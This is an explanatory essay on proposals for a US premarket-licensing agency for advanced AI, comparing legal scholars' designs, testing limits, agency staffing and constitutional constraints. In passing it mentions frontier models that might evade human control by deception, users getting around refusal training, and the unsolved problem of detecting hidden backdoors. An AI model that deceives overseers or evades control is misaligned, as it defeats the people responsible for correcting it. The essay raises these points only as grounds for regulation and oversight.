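# Should the United States have an FDA-style agency for advanced AI? The debate among legal scholars

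## What would an FDA-style agency for AI do, and who proposed it?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. An "FDA for AI" would have a similar power over advanced artificial intelligence. A developer would submit evidence about a system to a federal regulator, and could not sell or release the system until the regulator had judged that evidence. This is premarket approval, which legal writers also call approval regulation. It is a form of licensing, in which an activity, such as running a bank or perhaps training a large AI model, needs government permission that officials can refuse or withdraw.

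Congress has not created an FDA-style agency for AI. The proposal dates from 2017, when Andrew Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* that companies should need federal approval to sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, lists Altman's testimony among the calls for an "FDA for AI", along with Tutt's article and *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues.

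### How drug approval works

Most products can be sold in the United States without prior approval. If a product hurts somebody, the injured person can sue under tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and in serious cases a prosecutor can bring charges. Lawyers call this ex post control, or control after the fact. Drug law works ex ante, before the fact. Before selling a new drug, a company has to show that it is safe and effective, and the FDA does not have to show that it is dangerous. The company runs and pays for the trials, which have several phases.

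The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. Doctors may prescribe it off-label, for another use, but the manufacturer generally may not promote it for that purpose. Oversight continues after the drug goes on sale. Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, describe FDA supervision as starting before a product is designed and extending to monitoring on the market.

The Food and Drug Act of 1906 set minimum standards of purity and labelling, but anyone could still sell almost any non-narcotic drug to anyone. Tutt uses two disasters to explain how this changed. In the summer of 1937, a Tennessee manufacturer mixed sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial, with diethylene glycol to make it palatable to children. Diethylene glycol is a sweetish liquid commonly used as antifreeze, and the FDA already knew it was a deadly poison. The company did no toxicity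 tests on animals or people. As the deaths mounted, it tried to recall the medicine informally, without telling anyone that it was poisonous. More than a hundred people, many of them children, died before the FDA tracked down the remaining stock. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 followed, giving the FDA the power to review new drugs before sale.

The 1938 Act left much of the testing to the companies' discretion. In the autumn of 1960 an American firm applied to market thalidomide, a sedative already sold abroad, based on clinical work that included no controlled trials. The FDA held the application back for a year because the claims for the drug did not fit even cursory animal results. During that year, thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. The drug disabled thousands of children worldwide but only a handful in the United States. Those few cases occurred because the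 law let doctors give patients any unapproved drug if they called it an experiment, and the firm had already handed out tens of thousands of doses. In 1962 Congress required strictly controlled trials to prove both safety and efficacy.

Tutt sees a pattern in which the public accepts approval powers only after people have died, and urges Congress to act on algorithms before a comparable disaster. Thalidomide supports this argument better than sulfanilamide does, because the FDA used its premarket power to keep thalidomide off the American market even though its testing rules were weak. The sulfanilamide deaths are weaker evidence because a simple toxicity test would have caught the poison, and applying that lesson to AI assumes that similar tests exist for AI.

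### Tutt's argument for an algorithm agency

The argument begins with how programmers make software. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by more than 8,000 features, most of which its makers had chosen and weighted by hand. Giraffe, a 2015 chess program, worked out its own features by training for 72 hours, largely against itself, and by Tutt's account then played about as well as the best hand-built engines. The makers of a learned algorithm cannot say beforehand what it will do with an unfamiliar input, and its behavior is hard to explain afterwards. When IBM's quiz program Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", its engineers had several guesses about the reason but no ready way to stop the mistake from recurring.

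Medicines have the same two traits. Pfizer discovered Viagra's effect on erectile dysfunction while developing a heart drug, and many useful drugs work in ways nobody fully understands. Much of the FDA analogy's appeal is that drug approval can handle these traits, because it relies on trial results and doesn't require a theory of how the product works.

From unpredictability Tutt moves to the law of harm, where he finds three difficulties:

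- Responsibility is hard to measure. A self-driving car might cause a collision in order to avoid a worse one, and the law has a workable idea of a negligent person but none of a negligent algorithm.
- It is hard to trace. If a hiring program turns away too many women, the cause may be a programmer's slip, skewed training data, prejudice in the society that produced the data, or plain chance.
- It is hard to assign to a human being. One firm writes the code, another sells the training data, a third modifies the result, and a customer's employee clicks to confirm each decision.

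Tort and criminal law both depend on answers to these questions, and both act only after the damage is done. For many products, lawsuits and lost reputation still correct mistakes quickly enough. Tutt thinks they are too slow for algorithms that cause small harms over a long time, that very rarely cause a grave one, or that run a power grid or assist in surgery. His tests are whether judging the product requires expertise, whether feedback on failures comes late, and how bad a failure can be. He takes them from an earlier proposal by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl for an FDA for financial products. They apply to any safety agency, so the case for this one depends on how well a given class of algorithm meets them.

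Tutt sketches a scale of five types for identifying the algorithms that need attention. Type 0, the "white box", follows fixed instructions and is entirely deterministic. Type 1, the "grey box", is not deterministic, but people can easily predict and explain its behaviour. Type 2, the "black box", has emergent properties that make its behaviour difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Type 3, "sentient", can pass a Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough for a judge to take it for a person; Tutt equates this with human intelligence. Type 4, "singularity", can improve itself recursively. He expected the great majority of algorithms to sit low enough on the scale to escape federal scrutiny. That expectation now looks wrong, because most modern neural networks are black boxes in this sense, including those that recommend films. An algorithm's type therefore does little to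 distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones, and an agency would have to look mainly at the potential for harm. Tutt also names this as a basis for classification but gives no scale for it.

The agency could take on three roles, from mild to severe. As a standard-setter, it would classify algorithms, publish guidance on design and testing, and set performance standards, such as a maximum rate of fatal accidents for self-driving cars. It would also work out how to divide liability among coders, distributors and users. As what Tutt calls a soft-touch regulator, it would require disclosure. Firms might need only a certificate from an outside body that has inspected the code in confidence, or they might have to publish technical details they regard as trade secrets.

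The third role is premarket approval, which Tutt reserves for certain algorithms in certain applications. The developer would have to show that the algorithm is safe and effective for its intended use, and that there are satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. The agency could attach conditions, such as approving a cruise-control algorithm only for motorways. Anyone who marketed an unapproved algorithm or put an approved one to off-label use would face penalties. The off-label restriction is stricter than drug law, which leaves off-label prescribing to the doctor. Tutt would give all these powers to a single new federal agency because, he argues, existing agencies each see only part of the problem.

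### Licences for frontier models

An "intended use" is easier to specify for a cruise control than for a large language model, which may draft letters, write software and answer questions about viruses. Anderljung and colleagues start from that difficulty. They focus on frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI models that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control by deception. They say "could" because they want the rules to apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.

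The white paper lists 24 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities, policy institutes and a law firm. According to a note on its first page, being listed does not imply that an author agrees with every claim or that the author's employer endorses the paper. Citing it as the companies' position would therefore be a mistake.

Anderljung and colleagues identify three problems that rules for particular sectors, such as medicine or policing, would leave unsolved. The first is unexpected capabilities. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and there are too many possible tasks to test them all. Models also gain abilities after release, when users fine-tune them (train them further on their own data), connect them to tools, or find better ways to phrase requests. The second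 problem is deployment safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Some skills also have both legitimate and harmful uses. Persuasive writing, for example, is useful to both advertisers and propagandists.

Proliferation makes both problems worse. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one is vastly cheaper. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run, copy and alter the model. They might steal the weights or download them after an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes them for anyone to use and cannot in practice take them back. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A drug regulator can order a recall, and the FDA did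 eventually finish hunting for the last bottles of sulfanilamide. Copied weights cannot be recalled this way, which strengthens the case for deciding before release.

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks of regulation to address these problems. First, experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, which could later become legally binding. Second, regulators would need to know what developers are doing, through disclosure and reporting duties, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. Third, there would need to be a way to ensure compliance, with options ranging from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can publicise violations and impose fines, to licensing.

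A licence could be required for deployment or for development. A deployment licence would allow a developer to release a model widely once it had shown that it met the safety standards, and the paper compares this to the rule that companies may sell only properly tested drugs. A development licence would be required before training. It might require security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper gives several reasons for licensing development. Thieves can take a model before its release. Developers let paid testers and their own staff use models that the public has not seen. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer prefers to use them in-house and sell the output. A rule that applies only at the point of sale misses whatever happens earlier, as when doses of thalidomide reached patients as "experiments". Approval at the development stage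 is less common in American law, but the paper cites special certificates for experimental aircraft and the federal programme that registers and inspects laboratories holding dangerous pathogens.

The standards would tie the terms of release to the results of testing. If an assessment found that severe risks were extremely unlikely, frontier regulation would add no restrictions. If it was inconclusive, the developer might withhold the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model closely for, say, twelve months. The developer could release a model with both dangerous and safe uses with safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If nobody could confidently mitigate a model's severe risks, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers run a lighter assessment regularly after release, perhaps every three months.

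The authors qualify their proposal more than the label "FDA for AI" suggests. They reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate, and they thought that licences for the models of 2023 might be too burdensome. They warn that acting too early could lock in immature rules and hinder safety research, and that a regulator short of expertise could come to serve the firms it regulates, a problem known as regulatory capture. They concede that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute. As algorithms improve, increasingly capable models would fall below one candidate threshold, 10^26 computing operations in training. In a footnote, they say they take no view on which new or existing agency would be best suited to supervise.

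### Calo, Scherer, and Malgieri and Pasquale

Three other proposals share much of this diagnosis but differ in the remedy. The oldest is *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), by the law professor Ryan Calo. He opens with the Transportation Department, which could not tell whether software was making Toyota cars accelerate without warning and had to borrow engineers from NASA. His commission would be a small, permanent group of such experts. It would advise other agencies, legislators and courts, fund basic research, and bring together industry and public groups. It would have no power to approve or punish, because Calo thought general enforcement highly undesirable so early in the technology's life. He allowed that the commission might one day grow into a regulator. Among his examples of official error, he reports that some critics think the FDA cleared robotic surgery too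 quickly by treating it like ordinary keyhole surgery.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Matthew Scherer (2016), a practising attorney, outlines a statute creating an agency that could certify AI systems as safe but could not ban them. A developer could submit source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests before certifying the system. Certification would be voluntary, with tort law providing the incentive. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning the victim would not have to prove fault, and the victim could recover the whole sum from any one of them. Dean Ball (2025) proposes a related arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies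 under government authority would certify developers, and firms that opted in would gain protection from liability for their customers' misuse.

Scherer's scheme answers part of Tutt's complaint about the courts, because strict liability spares victims from having to prove fault. They must still prove that the system caused the harm, so a harm that nobody can trace to it goes uncompensated, and a firm that cannot pay has little to fear from the largest claims. Scherer rejects FDA-like powers because he expects a power to ban AI systems to stifle innovation, but he accepts that something as rigorous as drug approval might be necessary if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk. He therefore disagrees with supporters of licensing largely about the size of the danger.

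Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, law professors in Leiden and New York, worry about different harms, chiefly discrimination and unfair treatment. Their working paper, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), proposed a presumption that high-risk AI is unlawful until its developer justifies it. The fuller version, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), sets five requirements for a licence: security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They write mainly about European Union law and borrow their list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing, from the draft of the EU's AI Act. They admit that the standard may not look workable for companies of every size, and would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices.

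One of their arguments for acting early does not appear in the American papers. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many people who depended on it suffered distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the order was warranted, and conclude that a regulator that waits until a product is popular may do harm whether it bans the product or leaves it alone.

### Where the proposals agree and differ

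| Proposal | What it covers | When government acts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calo | Robots and AI generally | At any time, by advising | Nobody; there is no approval |
| Scherer | AI systems for commercial sale or use | Before sale if the developer asks; otherwise in court after harm | The developer shows safety to earn certification; a victim must prove negligence only if the system has it |
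| Tutt | Certain opaque, complex and dangerous algorithms | Before sale | The developer shows safety and efficacy for a stated use, and guards against misuse |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier models | Before wide release, possibly before training | The developer shows compliance with safety standards |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | AI in high-risk uses | Before commercial release | The provider shows that the system meets five requirements |

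All five proposals are based on the view that AI is too opaque for courts and legislatures to manage on their own, and that an expert public body should build up knowledge before the worst cases occur. Only three would require anyone to get permission, and one of those would require it just for the riskiest models.

The licensing proposals also depart from drug law in different ways. Tutt keeps the FDA's requirement that a product be both safe and effective. Anderljung and colleagues require only safety, so their regulator could approve a useless frontier model as long as it was not dangerous. Dropping the efficacy test makes sense for a product with no single purpose, but it leaves the regulator without the stated benefit that drug regulators weigh against risk. Anderljung and colleagues do say that a decision on release should take account of a model's benefits, but they would not make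 the developer prove any.

The proposals differ most sharply over what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A drug company that cannot prove its case may not sell its drug. Tutt would likewise keep unproven algorithms off the market, and Malgieri and Pasquale would do the same for high-risk systems. Scherer's statute would allow the product to be sold at the seller's own financial risk. Anderljung and colleagues would allow a model's release when testing has found no severe risk but leaves notable uncertainty, with restricted access to its weights and close monitoring afterwards. Their regime would therefore be more permissive than the FDA about inconclusive evidence, the problem drug approval exists to address.

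## Could a federal agency tell whether an AI model is safe?

Premarket approval depends on someone's ability to judge the evidence. Tutt's sample standard for self-driving cars requires 95% statistical confidence that the driving algorithm has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a limit Tutt takes from American road statistics for 2012. This is close to the simplest case a regulator would face, because a car has a known use and its fatal accidents are easy to count.

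Suppose a car's true rate of fatal accidents, r, is exactly the limit of 0.0000000113 per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal accident is then about e^(−rn). For driving that far without a fatal accident to count as proof at the 95% level, that chance must be no more than 5%, so rn must be at least about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). Dividing 3 by r gives about 265 million miles. A thousand test cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need more than two and a half years to drive that far.

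Driving 265 million miles is enough only if no fatal accident occurs. A single one raises the requirement to about 420 million miles, and even a car twice as safe as the limit would have only a 22% chance of finishing the first 265 million without one. Tutt's companion limit, 80 injuries per 100 million miles, takes fewer than four million injury-free miles to prove, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Safety takes longer to prove when the harm is rarer. This is a difficulty for frontier licensing, whose supporters worry most about catastrophes that have not yet happened.

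### Models without a fixed use

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) explains why licensing standards for general-purpose AI models are hard to write. It contrasts them with crash tests, which regulators can design because they know how cars crash. Developers do not build a general-purpose model for one task, and much of what customers will do with it is unknown when training ends. The article, by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and predicts that licensing would have worse side effects than disclosure or registration.

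The car standard also has a natural unit, the mile, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a chatbot. If a regulator counted conversations, the same formula would require three billion without a catastrophe to show that fewer than one in a billion leads to one. But the formula works only if the tests resemble actual use. Someone who wants weapons advice from a model will keep rephrasing the question until something works, and may then post it online, so a low average failure rate offers little assurance against deliberate misuse.

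Updates are a further difficulty because, strictly speaking, 265 million safe miles are evidence only about the software that drove them. Developers update models often, to fix bugs or keep up with changing conditions, and Guha and colleagues note that an update can alter a model's behaviour or expose it to new attacks. An agency would have to decide which updates need a new application. Requiring too many applications would delay security fixes, but requiring too few would let the model in use gradually become different from the one the agency approved.

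The FDA already has this problem with medical devices. By August 2024 it had authorized 950 AI-enabled devices, the first in 1995. Most were cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing device, a much less demanding standard than the trials for a new drug. The FDA has begun to use "predetermined change control plans," under which its original approval covers certain future changes that the manufacturer described in its application. Guha and colleagues report that these plans allow limited updates but not, for instance, use on a different group of patients, for whom the system may be less accurate. They see the FDA as an early indicator of how AI licensing might work, but doubt that its methods and timetable would suit frontier models.

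These arrangements are harder to apply to generative AI, because a system that writes free text has no short list of possible outputs to check. The FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices in August 2026. It has also reportedly started a pilot that lets some devices reach patients before authorization. If so, the agency the proposal is named after is experimenting with gathering evidence after release, at least for some products.

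A related objection is that agency review would be too slow. The FDA's median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for a standard application had fallen to 10.1 months, but researchers cited by Guha and colleagues found that the FDA may have saved the time by relying on weaker evidence. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a model could be out of date before a ten-month review ended. An agency could avoid some of the delay by starting its work before the model is finished, as one of the detailed licensing proposals suggests.

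### Measuring a danger and certifying safety

Testers can measure particular dangerous abilities. To find out whether a model can hack, for instance, they can have it attack a simulated company network. The need for such tests is growing. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own jumped significantly when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

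The conditions of a test limit what its results can show. If testers switch off a model's safeguards and nobody defends the network it attacks, they measure what the model can do when nothing restrains it. They don't learn whether an ordinary customer could get the released product to do the same, whether the attack would succeed against an alert security team, or whether the model would attempt one unasked, all of which a licensing agency would need to know.

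Tests can also show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because when a model fails to break into a network, the testers may have set it up badly. IFP explains that performance depends increasingly on scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it plan and use tools. Testers therefore have to experiment to find the most a model can do. They must also read hundreds of pages of a model's work to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. IFP calls testing for hidden backdoors and for resistance to deliberate attack an open research problem.

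A capability test also needs a baseline, because a regulator wants to know how much a model adds to what a determined person could already do. In 2023 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had helped students without scientific training identify four potential pandemic pathogens, and ways to obtain them, within an hour. Guha and colleagues browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. Their method is sound, though their result applies only to the chatbots of 2023 and not to later models.

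The American government's testing takes this narrower approach. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of the federal testing centre, lists its concerns as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark should help agencies determine a model's risk in chemistry. A bad score could justify restrictions, but the test cannot show whether a model is safe outside chemistry.

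An agency could therefore defend a decision to restrict a model more easily than a decision to certify one. If developers bore the burden of proving safety to the FDA's standard, an honest regulator might have to refuse every frontier model. The graded scheme of Anderljung and colleagues is better suited to existing tests, though the public would be relying on an agency's judgement of risk, without anything like the proof that a drug trial provides.

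### An approval process, stage by stage

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a fuller design for such an agency. Its model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft, more than the FDA. The process would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a large threshold of computation, and it would run as follows:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. This sets out the details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how its capabilities will progress. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
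2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile it draws up a Certification Basis, a list of specific requirements for legal release, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one. Tests on partly trained versions show whether capabilities are growing as predicted.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments. The regulator verifies them and checks the results against the list.
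4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions of legal release, with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

Starting early partly addresses the complaint about delay, because the regulator and developer would settle the tests while the model is still training. It also covers theft and in-house use, the risks that led Anderljung and colleagues to consider licences for development.

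Most of the difficulty lies in the Certification Basis. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that someone would have to write a specific and comprehensive list of requirements and devise a reliable experiment for each. It counts these as two of five main challenges, along with unsanctioned use inside the company, a computing threshold that may be a poor filter for safe models, and the burden on American innovation. Although the paper supports certification, it treats the necessary tests as unfinished and includes better evaluation techniques among its urgent recommendations.

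The choice of the FAA as a model deserves some scepticism. *Certified Safe* credits type certification with an impressive record, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified after delegating much of the work to Boeing. The crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. Aircraft engineers understand why planes crash far better than anyone understands why large AI models fail, yet the FAA still missed a fatal design flaw.

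### Who would do the judging?

Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire enough experts to write licensing criteria, review applications, watch for violations and withdraw licences. A new agency might also take experts from existing agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is already a small-scale test of this worry. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older name remains common.

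CAISI tests commercial models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes new agreements, announced in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include evaluations before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Major developers are evidently willing to let government staff examine unreleased models, which weakens the claim that an agency could never get access. But these agreements are voluntary, so a company can stop cooperating.

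CAISI is short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP's figure for the 2026 fiscal year is about $15 million, which includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a minimal programme and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to establish CAISI in law, thinks it should get close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

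IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, based on a salary at the top of the ordinary federal scale. $15 million would pay for about 43 such employees, with nothing left for computing. Senior researchers would cost more. None of these budgets covers a licensing agency, which would also have to process applications, inspect companies and defend its refusals in court. Still, $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, so the obstacle is more a lack of political will than a lack of money. It is harder to know whether enough good researchers would accept government pay.

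CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next resigned after three months, leaving the head of NIST to fill in (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

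Meanwhile, CAISI stopped publishing its research. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had already mentioned reports of an order to stop releasing test findings on frontier models. Some critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could now alter or play down findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, outsiders cannot check unpublished results, whereas the government's car-safety regulator publishes its crash-test data.

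Anderljung and colleagues would make up for thin government staffing by having independent outside experts examine each model. They also propose a broad standard-setting process and whistleblower protections, which would make it harder for one company to control what the regulator hears. These measures would help, but outside experts come from the same small pool, and many depend on the developers for access or income.

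To reduce that dependence, Guha and colleagues recommend paying auditors from a common pool, restricting the other services they may sell to the firms they examine, and creating a public body to oversee them. They cite some supporting evidence from an experiment in India, in which Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories and paid them from a central fund. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Auditing AI would be harder than measuring pollution, but auditors paid by the firms they examine would have the same incentive to please their clients.

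### Capture and the advantage of incumbents

The largest developers might welcome a licensing agency. Guha and colleagues suspect that some companies support regulation because only a few firms could meet the resulting standards. They cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state will require licences in health care. They also cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion, based on 63 of the 355 products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018.

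Much of the money in the drug figure goes on research that a company would need anyway, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Frontier AI is also expensive without a regulator. *Certified Safe* estimated that training the most capable models of 2024 cost over a hundred million dollars each, and projected a cost of a billion by 2027. A company spending that much would hardly base its decision to enter the market on the cost of an application. The objection is stronger for small firms and university groups that adapt open-weight models, if the rules apply to them. Guha and colleagues think they might, since smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Lowering the computing threshold to cover these smaller models could swamp the agency with applications, and developers abroad could ignore the rules altogether.

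Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to requiring permission at all. He argues that innovators should be free to try new things by default, and that a policy built around worst cases will prevent the best cases. This argument is strong where mistakes are small and a company can correct them, but much weaker for an open-weight release of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies. Thierer's default could coexist with a licence for a narrow class of models if officials kept the class narrow, though people who worry about regulatory capture do not expect them to.

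### Regulating the company instead

Some of these problems come from treating each model as a separate product. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a June 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes regulating the companies that develop frontier models. The rules would apply to firms with characteristics such as very high spending on AI research and development. Regulators would look at how each firm manages risk across all its work, much as a bank supervisor examines a bank's controls without approving every loan.

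Regulating companies rather than individual models would spare the agency from deciding when an updated model becomes a new one. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and leave most small developers alone. The test for which companies to regulate matters, though. Guha and colleagues criticise a Senate proposal to license only companies with large numbers of users, because OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. A test based on research spending would probably catch such a company sooner, but it could still miss a cheap breakthrough. And a well-run company can release a dangerous model by mistake, so someone would still have to test the models.

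Guha and colleagues would begin more modestly, with a system for reporting adverse events like those that the FDA and aviation authorities run. Developers and users would tell the government when an AI system caused harm, and officials could look for patterns before deciding what to regulate. Reporting needs fewer experts than licensing. It would also begin to supply the data on real use that premarket tests lack, since customers can quickly cover 265 million miles once a self-driving car is on sale. For frequent and limited harms, reporting may be the most practical way to learn whether a system is safe. It offers no protection against a first catastrophe, which Anderljung and colleagues had in mind when they proposed licences.

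## Should Congress create a new agency or rely on existing regulators?

Federal agencies already regulate AI inside the products they oversee. The FDA authorises medical devices that contain it, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates self-driving cars, and the FAA regulates drones. Congress could leave the work to these agencies and give them more money and better staff. Tutt considered and rejected this arrangement in 2017.

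### One regulator or many

Tutt's main example in favor of a single agency is an algorithm that can both drive a car and fly a plane. NHTSA would evaluate it in the car and the FAA would evaluate it in the plane, perhaps by different standards, and neither agency would readily learn from the other's work. Similarly, IBM's Watson might advise both doctors and bankers. Few people understand such systems, and Tutt thinks one agency could attract more of the best experts than ten agencies or fifty states competing for them.

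Tutt takes a further argument from *Making Credit Safer* (2008), by the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, which made the case for what became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bank regulators at the time had the power to protect borrowers, but their main mission was to protect the banks' profitability. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had the motivation but lacked the power, so neither acted. Tutt expects the same with algorithms, because many safety agencies will each have authority over a small share of them and little reason to develop expertise.

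The parallel with banking is imperfect. The bank regulators had a conflict of interest, whereas safety is the main purpose of NHTSA and the FAA. If these agencies handle AI badly, it will more likely be because they lack knowledge, which Congress could fix by lending them experts, as Calo proposed.

Sector regulators also know what failure looks like in their own field. A car whose software fails can often pull over, but a plane has to keep flying, so it may be right to hold the same algorithm to different standards in each. Tutt himself cites a useful rule from federal employment guidelines, which treated a hiring test as having an adverse impact if it selected one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. If a program shortlisted 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio would be 0.7, and the employer would have to justify using the program. Officials can apply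 this rule without knowing how a neural network works.

Tutt concedes part of this. He notes that agencies often share jurisdiction and that an industry may find two regulators harder to capture than one. He thinks a central agency's expertise would be valuable even if other agencies kept primary control of their own fields. Yet he wants the central agency to have ultimate authority over algorithmic safety in every kind of product, which would presumably let it overrule the FAA about aircraft. His proposal is easier to defend if existing regulators keep primary control.

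The case for a new agency is stronger for frontier models than for car software. The FDA may examine a medical device built on a general-purpose model, but no sector regulator is responsible for testing whether the underlying model can also attack a power company's network. CAISI tests for such dangers only when developers agree.

Alicia Solow-Niederman (2020), in *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, considers both sector regulation and a new body, such as an "FDA for algorithms" or a federal robotics commission, to be of limited use. She argues that the speed, complexity and unpredictability of AI strain the usual methods of administrative law, and that private firms hold most of the money and expertise. She fears private governance, in which companies' seemingly technical decisions regulate how people behave. She proposes bringing in public values earlier, by governing the data that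 developers use.

Rules about data would help with biased hiring software, whose faults often come from old personnel records, but they would do less about a model that learned to hack from ordinary public code. Her point about expertise is harder to answer, and it counts against sector regulators as much as against a new agency.

### Why approval power needs a statute

Only Congress, not the president, can give an agency the power to forbid the sale of lawful products, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to find that power in old statutes. For example, the FDA tried in the 1990s to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, nicotine. The Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco, and Congress granted that authority only in 2009.

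The tobacco case is part of the basis for the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. The Court applied the doctrine by name in 2022, when it stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using a general clause of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. Compulsory approval of frontier models would affect some of the most valuable companies in the world, so a regulator that based it on a general consumer-protection law would probably lose in court.

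After *Loper Bright* (2024), Congress would have to word an AI licensing law more carefully. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. A frontier model is hard to define in a statute, but Congress can still expressly delegate the definition to an agency. A licensing law could instruct the agency to set a computing threshold and revise it every year, within stated limits. If the law merely told the agency to stop "unsafe AI", companies could challenge each new definition in court.

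### How independent could the agency be?

Tutt wanted an agency with some insulation from politics. The FDA is a poor model because its commissioner serves under the health secretary, and the president can dismiss both at will. Tutt preferred the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director whom the president could remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Because a panel of appeals court judges had recently held this arrangement unconstitutional, Tutt named a fallback in a footnote, a commission like the FTC with several members protected from dismissal at will.

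The Supreme Court has since rejected both designs. Tutt had called the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "remarkably nimble, powerful, scalable, and effective". In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court held that the president must be able to dismiss the Bureau's director at will. President Trump dismissed a director in February 2025, and the acting replacement soon told staff to stop most of their work.

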